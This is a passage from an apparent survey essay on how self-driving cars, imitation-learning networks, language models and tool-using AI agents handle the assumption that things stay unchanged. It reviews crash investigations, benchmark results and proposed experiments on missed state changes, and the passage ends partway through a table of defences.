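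This was primarily a perception failure. The car misjudged where the woman was at the moment of impact. In Tempe, by contrast, the sensors had located a moving person, but the software wrongly predicted that she would stay where she was. Persistence may have contributed if the misleading track was an older position carried forward, but Exponent's published account does not establish whether it was. The map error does not show a persistence failure either, because there is no evidence that the label was ever correct.

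A suitable persistence assumption could have prevented the dragging. The woman had been in front of the car, and nothing indicated that she had moved clear. If the car's software had kept her in its model until it had evidence that she had left, it would have had a reason not to move the car. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not track them. With no record of a person there, it acted as though the space was clear, as an agent would under the closed-world assumption.

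Exponent also found that the software had predicted paths for the other car and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but had not accounted for what the collision might do, including that she might land in the Cruise car's lane. Exponent considered this a contributing factor, although it thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. It added that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

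### Cars that do not restart

Uber's engineers specified how the software should treat an object with no history. Behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning, trains a network without such rules. The network receives an observation, such as a camera image, and learns to output the action an expert took in the same situation.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks in a driving simulator to imitate an automated expert that obeyed traffic lights and stopped for cars and pedestrians. The networks received an image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Some of the cars they controlled stopped and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

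This can arise from the training data. The simulator recorded the expert's driving ten times a second. Suppose the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and then presses the throttle. Of the 300 records with a speed of zero, 299 have no throttle. A network that outputs "no throttle" whenever the speed is zero is right on 99.7% of these records, whatever color the light is. Learning when to press the throttle would reduce its training error only slightly, as with the model that always predicts a working payroll program.

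Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failure to inertia if the car had not tried to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. They suggested that the data grew faster in quantity than in variety, because most driving consists of a few common behaviours.

Their broader results for an empty town, without other cars or pedestrians, were more mixed:

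| Test conditions | Success after 10 hours of data | Success after 100 hours | Ran out of time after 10 hours | Ran out of time after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The last row shows that a tenfold increase in data can fall far short of fixing a learned driver. However, the extra data helped in one of the three conditions, and a car can run out of time for reasons other than inertia.

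The network needs the car's speed to judge when to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it as an input, although removing it would have stopped the network from relying on it directly. They also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, which makes the image-processing part more likely to respond to traffic lights and open road. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% with no traffic, from 54% to 56% with regular traffic and from 13% to 24% with dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

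### When extra information makes driving worse

The inertia problem is an example of causal confusion, in which a network mistakes something that accompanies an expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This works on recordings of the expert, who has already seen a pedestrian and braked. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light does not brake.

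A stopped car can get stuck in the same way. In the recordings, the expert brakes for a red light, which brings the speed to zero. Once the network is driving, its own outputs determine the speed. When its speed input is zero, it applies no throttle, so the speed stays at zero.

To test for causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on five simple control tasks and video games. Only one network in each pair could see the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a symbol on the screen. Both networks learned to predict the expert's actions on new recordings with almost no error, but the one that saw previous actions needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

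Dequan Wang and others found a similar result in a driving experiment, which de Haan and colleagues reprinted. In a simulation based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them. But when driving, it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the other network. The collision figures varied widely, but a developer who looked only at prediction accuracy would have chosen the network that drove worse.

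An experimenter could identify the real cause by switching the dashboard light on and off and watching whether the expert brakes. De Haan and colleagues proposed a similar method, which trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, tries different subsets in the environment and keeps the subset that performs best. This took tens of trial runs on two of the control tasks. These trials are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real road the car would ignore something important in some of them.

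### Repeating the last action

Even without a brake light or a record of its previous action, a network can often work out that action by comparing two successive images, and learn to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, called a network that repeats its previous action a copycat. In their example of a car at a red light, a copycat correctly predicts all of the expert's actions except the first press of the throttle. When the copycat drives the car itself, it never presses the throttle.

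Wen and colleagues tested whether networks trained to imitate experts copied previous actions in six simulated robot tasks. The networks saw the positions of a robot's joints at two successive moments but not their velocities. Another network then predicted each robot's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. The prediction error for the imitator was about a third of that for the expert in Half-Cheetah, a running task, and less than a thirtieth in Humanoid. Some Half-Cheetah imitators never started moving, and a walking robot fell because it kept one knee extended.

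Wen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without removing the history. They trained a second network to guess the previous action from the first network's internal summary of what it had seen, and trained the first network to make that guess fail. Because the second network was also told the correct next action, the first had no incentive to discard information that was useful for choosing it. The table shows average rewards for four of the tasks:

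| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two observations with the fix | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks, because one set of positions doesn't show a robot's speed. Past observations can therefore be useful even if they encourage copying. The fix helped little when the networks learned from images, which many driving systems use to detect what is on the road.

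### What persists is the action

The software in Tempe predicted that an object would stay where it was. A copycat repeats its own previous action without making any such prediction, so it may stay stopped even when its camera clearly shows that the light has turned green. Looking again doesn't help, because the network has learned to give new evidence too little weight.

The learned default is also hard to detect by comparing predictions with results. A monitor that predicted the stopped car would stay at zero speed would always be right, because the car's own behaviour makes the prediction come true. The monitor would need to check for progress instead, as the time limit in Codevilla and colleagues' test did. In Tempe, by contrast, the error appeared in the data within a fraction of a second, when an object assumed to be still was detected in a different place.

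### Changes to the two defaults

Uber's engineers could find and rewrite the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking, left Volvo's braking system on and put a second employee in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show how much the retained positions contributed, because Uber had also improved how the software classified objects and which goals it considered for them.

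The inertia problem can't be fixed by rewriting a single rule. A general remedy, called DAgger, is to let the network act, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. For a car stuck at a green light, this would add many examples of applying the throttle at zero speed. In Wen and colleagues' Walker task, 1,000 expert queries raised the reward to 2,170, close to the expert's, but 100 queries raised it only to 701. On a real road, the car would have to make a mistake before the expert could correct it.

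Later researchers have looked for remedies that need no expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied a system's starting state and used the results to decide which inputs to hide. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm, which are much simpler than driving.

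Researchers also disagree about the cause of these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites one work that attributes them not to causal confusion but to feedback, which takes the network into situations that were rare in its training data. The paper describes the problem as unsolved. Each form has needed either its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

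## Tests of how language models reason about what changes, 2022–2026

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Like a network that learns to drive from recordings, it could pick up a persistence assumption that nobody wrote into it. To test for this, researchers describe a small world in words, list some actions and ask the model what is true afterwards. The model only answers the question, so it cannot check its prediction against the world.

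A useful test for a persistence default needs separate scores for cases where something changes and cases where nothing does. A model that strictly assumed persistence would get every case of the first kind wrong but every case of the second kind right. Wrong answers about changes are not enough to show a persistence default, because a model that guesses also gives them.

### GPT-4 as the engine of a text game

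Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, reported scores of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-4. They collected 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about common sense and elementary science, such as mixing paint. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these, with up to ten cases per action verb in which something changed and up to ten in which nothing did. GPT-4 received the complete current state, a structured list of about ten objects and their properties, and had to predict the state after one action. Because the starting state was always correct, errors could not build up across steps.

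Wang and colleagues also separated changes by cause. If the player turns on a sink, the action changes the sink from off to on, and the game's rules then fill the cup standing in it. They called the filling an environment-driven change. The category includes both indirect effects like this one and changes that would happen whatever the player did, such as a pan warming on a stove that is already on.

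These are the scores when GPT-4 had rules written by a person:

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Form of the answer | Right when something changes | Right when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action's own changes | Complete state | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| The action's own changes | Differences only | 68.4% | 90.2% |
| Environment-driven changes | Complete state | 38.6% | 73.8% |
| Environment-driven changes | Differences only | 22.2% | 92.3% |
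| Both together | Complete state | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| Both together | Differences only | 51.6% | 73.9% |
| (A strict persistence rule) | Either | 0% | 100% |

When GPT-4 wrote out the complete state, it failed in about a quarter of the cases where it only had to copy the state it had just read, for either kind of change. A persistence rule would never fail in those cases. When GPT-4 listed only the differences, its scores for environment-driven changes were much closer to the rule's.

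The experimenters' choice of format probably explains some of this apparent persistence. A list of differences works like the add and delete lists in STRIPS. If the model omits an object, the program that reads the answer keeps the object's old properties. If the model has to write out every value again, it can get any of them wrong. Wang and colleagues ran the test with human-written rules, model-written rules and no rules. Asking for differences instead of every value raised all nine scores for unchanged cases and lowered seven of the nine for changed cases.

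One result does look like a failure to consider a change. When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change in one step, it left more old values in place, including values it updated correctly when predicting only environmental changes, so it evidently could apply the relevant law but did not always do so. Other errors involved temperatures or camera settings, where the model also had to calculate the new value or know something about photography.

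Four of the researchers tried the task on the five games where GPT-4 had done worst. They averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4, though they had chosen the cases so that GPT-4 would get about half right.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, later used the same data to train a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate a larger model's answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward either for exactly correct predictions or for a score tailored to the task:

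| Model | Right when nothing changes | Right when something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Small model, reward for exact answers | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Small model, tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, from the 2024 study | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Judging by these figures, nothing changed in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always copied the old state would score about 59% overall. That is higher than the small model's score with the simpler reward and only six points below GPT-4's. The simpler reward raised the small model's accuracy by 34.7 points on unchanged cases and 8.9 points on changed ones. As with the model that always predicts a working payroll program, most of the improvement came from learning to predict no change. The small model still got a third of the changes right, so it was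 not always copying the old state.

### Blocks that become stable

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test of reasoning about indirect effects. Its questions are about eight standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and moving crates by truck. The test set has 3,498 questions, each about the result of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Some are true-or-false, and others need a free answer, such as a list of everything true of a particular block after the actions.

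Part of the test includes laws that make some facts depend on others. A block is "clear" if no block is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Moving one block can therefore make another stable, although the description of the move mentions neither property. The longest chains of dependence had four links.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got none of the free-answer questions with the added laws right, compared with between 67% and 88% of comparable questions without them, depending on the type of question and the number of actions. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, got 18.4% of the questions with the added laws right.

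These scores are less informative than they look. The published standard errors imply that o1-preview got 7 questions right out of 38. Many of the questions ask for a full list, so a model could derive several indirect effects correctly and still fail by leaving one out. Both models did much better on true-or-false questions about the same laws:

| Number of actions | GPT-4o, free answer | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, free answer | o1-preview, true or false |
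|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 81% | 25% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 57% | 23% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 57% | 8% | 71% |

GPT-4o may have been guessing after the longer sequences, since guessing would earn about 50% on the true-or-false questions and each of those scores is based on at most 21 questions. Handa and colleagues found that its free-form answers often did not mention the dependent properties, even though the prompt defined them. They suspected that GPT-4o had memorised the published versions of these domains, which lack the added laws. By contrast, o1-preview identified most of the dependent properties but had trouble with negated ones.

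Another result from Handa and colleagues is evidence against a firm persistence default. Some facts in these domains never change, such as which places connect to each other. A model that applied a persistence rule would be as accurate about them after 19 actions as after one. But all the models tested became less accurate about these facts as the sequences got longer, while their accuracy on facts that actions change directly stayed about the same. The researchers compared this decline to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long document.

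The models were also about 12% less accurate on questions about facts that were false. An agent with a complete list of true facts could answer these questions easily by making the closed-world assumption that anything not on the list is false.

### One action at a time

*ProRAC* improves scores on such questions by having the model keep a written record of the state. For each action, the model receives the complete current state and writes out the complete next one. It answers the question only after the last action. In the "Mystery" domain, this raised scores on questions about effects from 46% to 91% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.

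If a model gets the answer right one action at a time, it probably already had the law that connects the action to its effects. However, the prompts for single actions also contained hand-written descriptions of the domain and worked examples, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Copying the state forward can also reduce accuracy. In the Visitall domain, where the initial state lists every connection between places, GPT-4o's score on questions about the whole state fell from 80% to 53%.

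*ProRAC* also reports mistakes in ActionReasoningBench's answer key. For instance, the key marks one sequence as possible although it requires a hoist to put down a crate it is not holding. The researchers corrected the mistakes they noticed but could not check every question, so small differences between scores on this benchmark mean little.

The team also sorted the models' errors under the frame, ramification and qualification problems, but did not count how many fell under each. The "frame" group includes both unwarranted changes, which a persistence rule prevents, and missed updates, which it can cause. Even a count of frame errors would therefore not show whether the models had such a rule.

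The other two labels fit loosely. The example of a ramification error is a model that moves one block off another and does not realise that the lower block is now clear. In the similar domain of crates and hoists, though, the prompt lists the equivalent change among the effects of lifting a crate. A model that missed it there would be overlooking a stated effect, rather than failing to derive an unstated one. The team used "qualification" for models that rejected possible actions because they had added preconditions. The classical qualification problem is nearly the reverse, since it concerns real obstacles that nobody listed.

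### Which facts matter on the way to the library

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) turned Dennett's version of the frame problem, which concerns what is relevant, into a single prompt. The model plays a city guide who knows ten facts, including that a car has broken down, that an apartment building could collapse at any moment and that mimosa is in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds that the path near a café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

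Thirteen models answered five times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60. It graded its own answers too, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models ranged from 0 to 28.

The prompt has no map, so there is no correct route, and the grades partly reward clear explanation. More importantly, the prompt already reduces the city to ten sentences, which is help that Dennett's robots did not have, and it states every change. The test therefore never requires a model to work out what an action has changed. A model could get full marks and still fail to predict that deleting `rates.dat` stops the payroll program.

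### Grids and clockwork worlds

Two tests from autumn 2026 used newer models. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 256 numbered cells, exact rules and a list of up to 64 events, such as reflecting a region or sliding an object until it hits an obstacle. The models had to write out the final grid in one answer, without tools. This comes close to a direct test for a persistence default, because the study scored cells that should have changed separately from cells that should have ended with their starting values, and compared each answer with a copy of the starting grid.

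With no events, all six models copied the grid almost perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. OpenAI and others had already released stronger models by then, so these figures are not an upper limit. After 64 events, the share of correct cells was as follows:

| Model | Usable answers, out of 192 | Cells correct | Cells a copy of the starting grid would get right |
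|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 191 | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 58 | 90.5% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5 | 148 | 62.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 151 | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 138 | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 137 | 52.4% | 50.9% |

MiniMax M2.5 scored almost the same as a copy of the starting grid would, but it was not copying. A copy gets every unchanged cell right and every changed cell wrong, while most of the incorrect grids from every model had errors in both groups. After 16 or more events, all six models were more accurate on unchanged cells than on changed ones. A weak tendency to assume that cells stay the same would produce this difference, but so would ordinary competence, since a cell that no event touches needs no calculation.

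The answer format also affects the results here, but in the opposite direction from the text games. The models listed only the cells that were not empty, and the scoring program made a closed-world assumption by treating any missing cell as empty. A model that omitted an occupied cell therefore appeared to have erased it, whereas in a list of changes the same omission would have meant that the cell stayed the same.

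*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict changes that happen without any action. In one part of the benchmark, eight models read the initial state of a simulated world and predicted, stage by stage and without feedback, how it would develop. Scores range from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses a real change or predicts a false one. A prediction counts only if it gives the right property and the right new value, so a model that always predicted no change would score 0.

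When the prompt spelled out the rules, five of the eight models scored between 0.56 and 0.72 and the others between 0.24 and 0.44. When it described the rules only loosely, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15, though they scored between 0.28 and 0.50 on a separate measure of whether they identified which rules would take effect. They predicted changes, often of roughly the right kind, but got the values wrong.

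Chen and colleagues took the drop as evidence that the models depend on the text of the rules and have not mastered how the worlds work. That may be too harsh, because the loose descriptions omit details, so anyone would have to guess some of the values. The test also has only six worlds. Still, a model with a strong persistence default would predict too few changes, and that one error does not account for the scores.

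### Stored states and recomputed ones

A model's answers alone are not enough to determine how it produced them. It might store each fact and keep it until something changes it, as STRIPS does, or it might work out the current state from the text when needed.

In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas examined two early language models, BART and T5, as they read stories in which objects changed. A simple linear calculation on the models' internal activity could recover an object's current properties. Altering that activity predictably changed what the models wrote next, so the models were using this information.

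In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Andreas trained models to give the final order of some objects after a series of swaps. Each model learned one of two procedures. One, an associative scan, combines neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then combines those, until a single rearrangement covers the whole series. Eight swaps would take three rounds. The other starts by computing whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

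Neither procedure moves from one complete state to the next. An object that no swap touches keeps its place because the combined rearrangement leaves it there, without a separate rule to protect it. In this task, persistence therefore looks more like a result of recomputing the state than a stored default. But each swap fully specifies what moves, so the experiment can't show how a model treats a fact that the text has stopped mentioning.

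Results from larger models suggest that they do much of this state tracking in writing. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) asked models to predict what a computer program would output or what values it would hold at a certain point. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with written reasoning switched on and 25.2% with it off. On the two types of question about a program's state, switching it off lowered the model's scores from about 65% to between 8% and 13%, and a DeepSeek model's scores from 53% and 40% to less than 1%. These drops should have been much smaller if the models kept an accurate state ready for use without writing it out.

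### Why a model might miss a change

Suppose a model reads that the payroll program is running and uses `rates.dat`, and then that an agent has deleted `rates.dat`. If the model still describes the program as running, at least three explanations are possible.

The model may have an inertia default, repeating a fact's last reported value unless the text reports a new one. This could explain why GPT-4 left old values in place in the text games, but not why models changed many facts for no reason.

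Alternatively, a model may be bad at keeping track of a state over a long text. This would explain why accuracy falls as the number of events grows, why models make errors in both directions, and why handling one action at a time helps. It does not explain why GPT-4 made many errors after a single action in a world of ten objects, or why GPT-4o left out indirect effects even after only one action.

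The third possibility is that the model imitates what people write. Few writers report that the walls stayed the same colour after somebody moved a chair, and many leave out consequences that a reader could work out. A model that learned from such text might omit the payroll program from its account without representing whether the program still runs. The gap between free answers and true-or-false answers in ActionReasoningBench is consistent with this explanation, but also with Handa and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o had memorised the original domains. A model might also learn to expect changes in whatever the text mentions, if writers mostly mention an object when something happens to it. These are conjectures, and neither benchmark measured how often training text reports that something stayed the same.

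An experiment could separate the three by using pairs of short stories. In one story of each pair the agent deletes `rates.dat`, and in the other it deletes a file that the payroll program does not use. The model would have to give an explicit value for every fact in a direct question, so that the format could not turn an omission into persistence or deletion. The explanations predict different results:

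| Version of the test | Inertia default | Weak tracking | Imitation of what people report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story, direct question about the program | Answers "running" in both stories | Right in both | Right in both |
| The same question after 50 unrelated steps | Still answers "running" in both | Errors in both stories | Little difference |
| Short story, open request to describe the result | Describes the program as running in both | Right in both | Often leaves the program out |
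| Short story and open request, after more training on text that reports what stayed the same and what followed | Little difference | Little difference | Leaves the program out less often |

A model could have more than one of these weaknesses, and then the size of each effect would matter more than its presence. The experimenters would also have to ask separately whether a program can run without a file it needs. If a model gets that question wrong, it does not know the rule, and its answers about the stories would not distinguish between the explanations.

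## Language-model agents with tools: changes missed during a task, 2022–2026

A model that answers questions about a story has only the text, but an agent with tools can check whether something has changed. For example, it can find out whether a payroll program still runs by starting it and reading the result. Whether the agent catches a change therefore depends on both how well it reasons and whether it checks.

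### The log as a record of the world

Most of these agents run the same loop, which the ReAct method helped popularise after its publication in October 2022. A program sends the language model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to list a folder's contents. The program runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back. The loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

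*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives a formal version of this loop. In simplified form:

> tool state + tool call → output text + new tool state
>
> next prompt = old prompt + tool call + output text

The tool state is whatever the tools act on, such as the contents of a disk or a calendar. The model never receives it. It receives only the output texts, each of which describes part of the tool state at the moment of one call. For the disk agent, a few minutes of work might look like this:

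| Time | What happens | What the log gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent lists a folder | `notes.txt`, edited yesterday; `survey.csv`, last edited in 2023 |
| 10:02 | A colleague corrects `survey.csv` | Nothing |
| 10:03 | The agent moves `notes.txt` to the second disk | "Moved" |
| 10:05 | The agent chooses its next action | |

At 10:05, the prompt still contains the 10:00 folder listing, word for word. If the model treats that listing as current, it has made a persistence assumption, although nobody wrote one into the program. The loop also allows the model to list the folder again.

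Unlike a STRIPS state, which drops a file's old location when the file is moved, the log keeps the old listing and adds a later line that overrides it, so the model has to combine the two every time it chooses an action. The model can therefore overlook a change it made itself, even though the log records that change. When the log grows too long for the model, the program drops or summarises the oldest entries, and the agent may lose facts that are still true. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) add in *Belief-State Engine* that two logs can support exactly the same conclusions about the world and still lead the model to different actions because their wording or order differs.

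### The STRIPS rule returns

Some designers gave the agent an explicit record of the current state. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two such systems from 2023. Statler stores the state in a structured format and updates it based on the agent's actions. LLM-DP keeps a set of known facts and a set of beliefs, revises both as the agent makes observations, and uses them to write problems for a classical planner. According to Agarwal and colleagues, LLM-DP assumes that only the agent changes the world, and Statler cannot account for outside changes either. Shakey's designers had made the same assumption as LLM-DP fifty years earlier.

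Their own system, L3M+P, is for household robots and accepts news of outside changes. It stores facts such as "the red pen is in Gary's hand". If someone tells the robot that Gary has put the pen on the table, a language model lists the facts to remove and the facts to add:

> new facts = old facts − removed facts + added facts

This is the STRIPS rule, except that a language model writes the two lists for each reported event, after the system retrieves the stored facts that seem relevant. In STRIPS, a designer wrote the lists in advance for each action. Stored facts on neither list persist. A separate program rejects updates that have the wrong form, but it cannot check whether a well-formed update is true.

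Agarwal and colleagues tested several versions in a simulated household where people moved objects and switched lights and taps on or off. The language model was GPT-4o:

| Version | Updates it recorded correctly | Plans that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Starting facts only, no updates | None attempted | 67.5% |
| Updates, with every stored fact in the prompt | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Updates, with a search for relevant facts | 96% | 87.5% |
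| The same, with a check on the form of each update | 98% | 90% |

The robot in the first row assumed that nothing changed, and two-thirds of its plans still worked because most of the changes were irrelevant to its tasks. The robot in the second row was told about every change but did only slightly better, because it recorded many of them wrongly. For example, when told that Jessica had turned off the laundry-room light, GPT-4o removed the fact that the light was in the laundry room and left "the light is on" in place. A later plan had the robot turn the light off again.

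In a second simulator, changes happened while the robot was working. Clean dishes became dirty again, for example, or someone moved the dirty ones. One version of the robot heard about the changes and made a new plan each time. The other had only its view of the room and made a new plan only when an action failed. Each attempted 20 instances of five tasks:

| Task | Told about changes | Sight only |
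|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 65% | 15% |
| Wash dishes | 85% | 0% |
| Clean a bed | 90% | 5% |
| Discard broken objects | 70% | 10% |
| Keep food cold | 65% | 55% |

A plate that gets dirty again does not make any action fail, so the second robot had no reason to return to it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this robot might have done better if it had looked for changes. The first robot's advantage also depended on someone announcing the changes, and they consider it unreasonable to expect people to report every event in a home.

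### Errors the agent reads past

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) bears on how often agents with the ordinary loop miss changes, because it classifies the reasons agents fail at long tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, adding steps to the tasks to find where success collapsed. A language model then sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. On a sample of 40 runs, its labels agreed with a person's at κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people's labels agreed at 0.61.

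One category covers disturbances in the environment and changes that the agent does not detect. In a database example, the columns are renamed partway through a task, and the agent keeps querying the old names. Some queries fail, and others return wrong answers without an error. In an operating-system example, a command fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent misses the error message and issues further commands that depend on the first.

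The database example is an outside change, and the permission example is a failed effect. The category for mistakes that accumulate includes a very similar case, where an invalid command fails silently and the agent treats it as successful. The number of runs in any one category would therefore not show how many failures came from assuming persistence.

As tasks got longer, planning errors and lost or ignored information became the main causes of failure, ahead of changes missed during the task. For example, an agent that deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data has made a planning error, even if its information is up to date.

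Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that was reorganising files while a cloud service renamed and moved the folders. The agent received "file not found" errors, took them for temporary faults and kept using the old folder structure. They present this partly as a conceptual illustration, so it is weak evidence that such accidents are common. But the mechanism is plausible, and checking again would not necessarily prevent such an accident, because the agent had already misinterpreted evidence of the change.

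### Ignoring the clock

A log records the order of events but often not the time between them. If a user asks for a share price twice, the model's input is much the same whether the requests are ten seconds or ten hours apart.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which hardly change, to stock markets. In each conversation, the agent has earlier used a tool to fetch information that would answer the user's last question. Every conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question.

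At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. Cheng and colleagues discarded the versions on which the judges were unsure. That left 1,112 in which people clearly wanted a new call and 1,904 in which they clearly wanted a direct answer. The score gives the two groups equal weight:

> score = ½ × (share of the first group in which the model calls the tool + share of the second group in which it does not)

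An agent that never looks again scores 50%. So does one that always looks again, and so does a coin.

No model reached 65% even with the time on every message. This result is more informative than the score of about 50% without timestamps, when even a perfect reasoner would have had to guess how much time had passed. Cheng and colleagues describe agents as assuming by default that the world does not change. The score alone cannot establish this, because it falls equally when a model repeats a call for no reason, and they found errors of that kind too. The models seem to have had no good estimate of how quickly different facts go out of date, which Dean and Kanazawa had tried to supply with a decay rate for each fluent.

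The standard here is what people preferred, not whether the information had really changed. Prompt instructions helped most models only a little, while further training on this decision worked better. *ChronoState* (2026) instead gives the model the elapsed time as a numerical signal outside the visible prompt, and tests whether the model can combine it with a recorded state to decide if that state is still usable. It does not test the rest of the agent's loop.

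### Benchmarks that do not wait

In most agent benchmarks, as in the situation calculus, nothing happens until the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which time keeps passing while the agent works. The agent uses a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and messages can arrive while the model is still generating its next tool call.

The benchmark groups its tasks by the ability they test. In an "adaptability" task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and the agent must update the calendar if Kaida suggests another property or time. In a "time" task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A program checks every action that changes something against a human-written solution.

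Froger and colleagues ran the "time" tasks twice, once normally and once with the model's thinking time removed from the clock. Instant replies helped every model. These are the success rates for two of them:

| Model | Long sequences of actions | Adaptability | Time | Time, with instant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 26.7% |

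GPT-5 missed every deadline at its high reasoning setting, but succeeded 5.2% of the time at its minimal one. More reasoning helped it with the other tasks, but on timed tasks the log gets older while the model reasons.

The lower adaptability scores do not show that agents failed to notice changes, because the tasks differ from those in the first column and the program adds alerts about important events to the prompt before each call to the model. Kaida's message, for example, would normally come with an alert. Gaia2 therefore mostly tests whether an agent responds correctly to changes it is told about, as L3M+P did when people announced changes. In the `survey.csv` example, by contrast, the agent gets no alert about the colleague's edit at 10:02.

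Newer models still have trouble with timing. *Words to World* (October 2026) includes tasks in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons, and fifteen of these tasks have timing requirements. Anthropic's Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met all the requirements on 10 of the fifteen, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol, running in Codex, each did so on 8. With so few tasks, a difference of two means little. Opus 5 did worse in two other agent programs, so the software around the model also affects the results. Some agents scheduled an action for the right time without making sure it would take effect in time.

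### Between the check and the action

Even if an agent checks again before acting, things can change between the check and the action. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong measured how many ordinary tasks contain this kind of gap. They took 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work from an existing benchmark and examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each. In 56 of the tasks, one call read something that a later call relied on being unchanged.

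That figure measures exposure, not how often anything changes during the gap or how often the change would matter. Much of what people do on computers is exposed in the same way. For example, anyone who reads a calendar and then books a meeting relies on the calendar staying the same for a few seconds.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
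|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rephrases the user's request so that it asks for fresh checks or single-step actions | Exposed plans fell from 55 of 66 to 53 |
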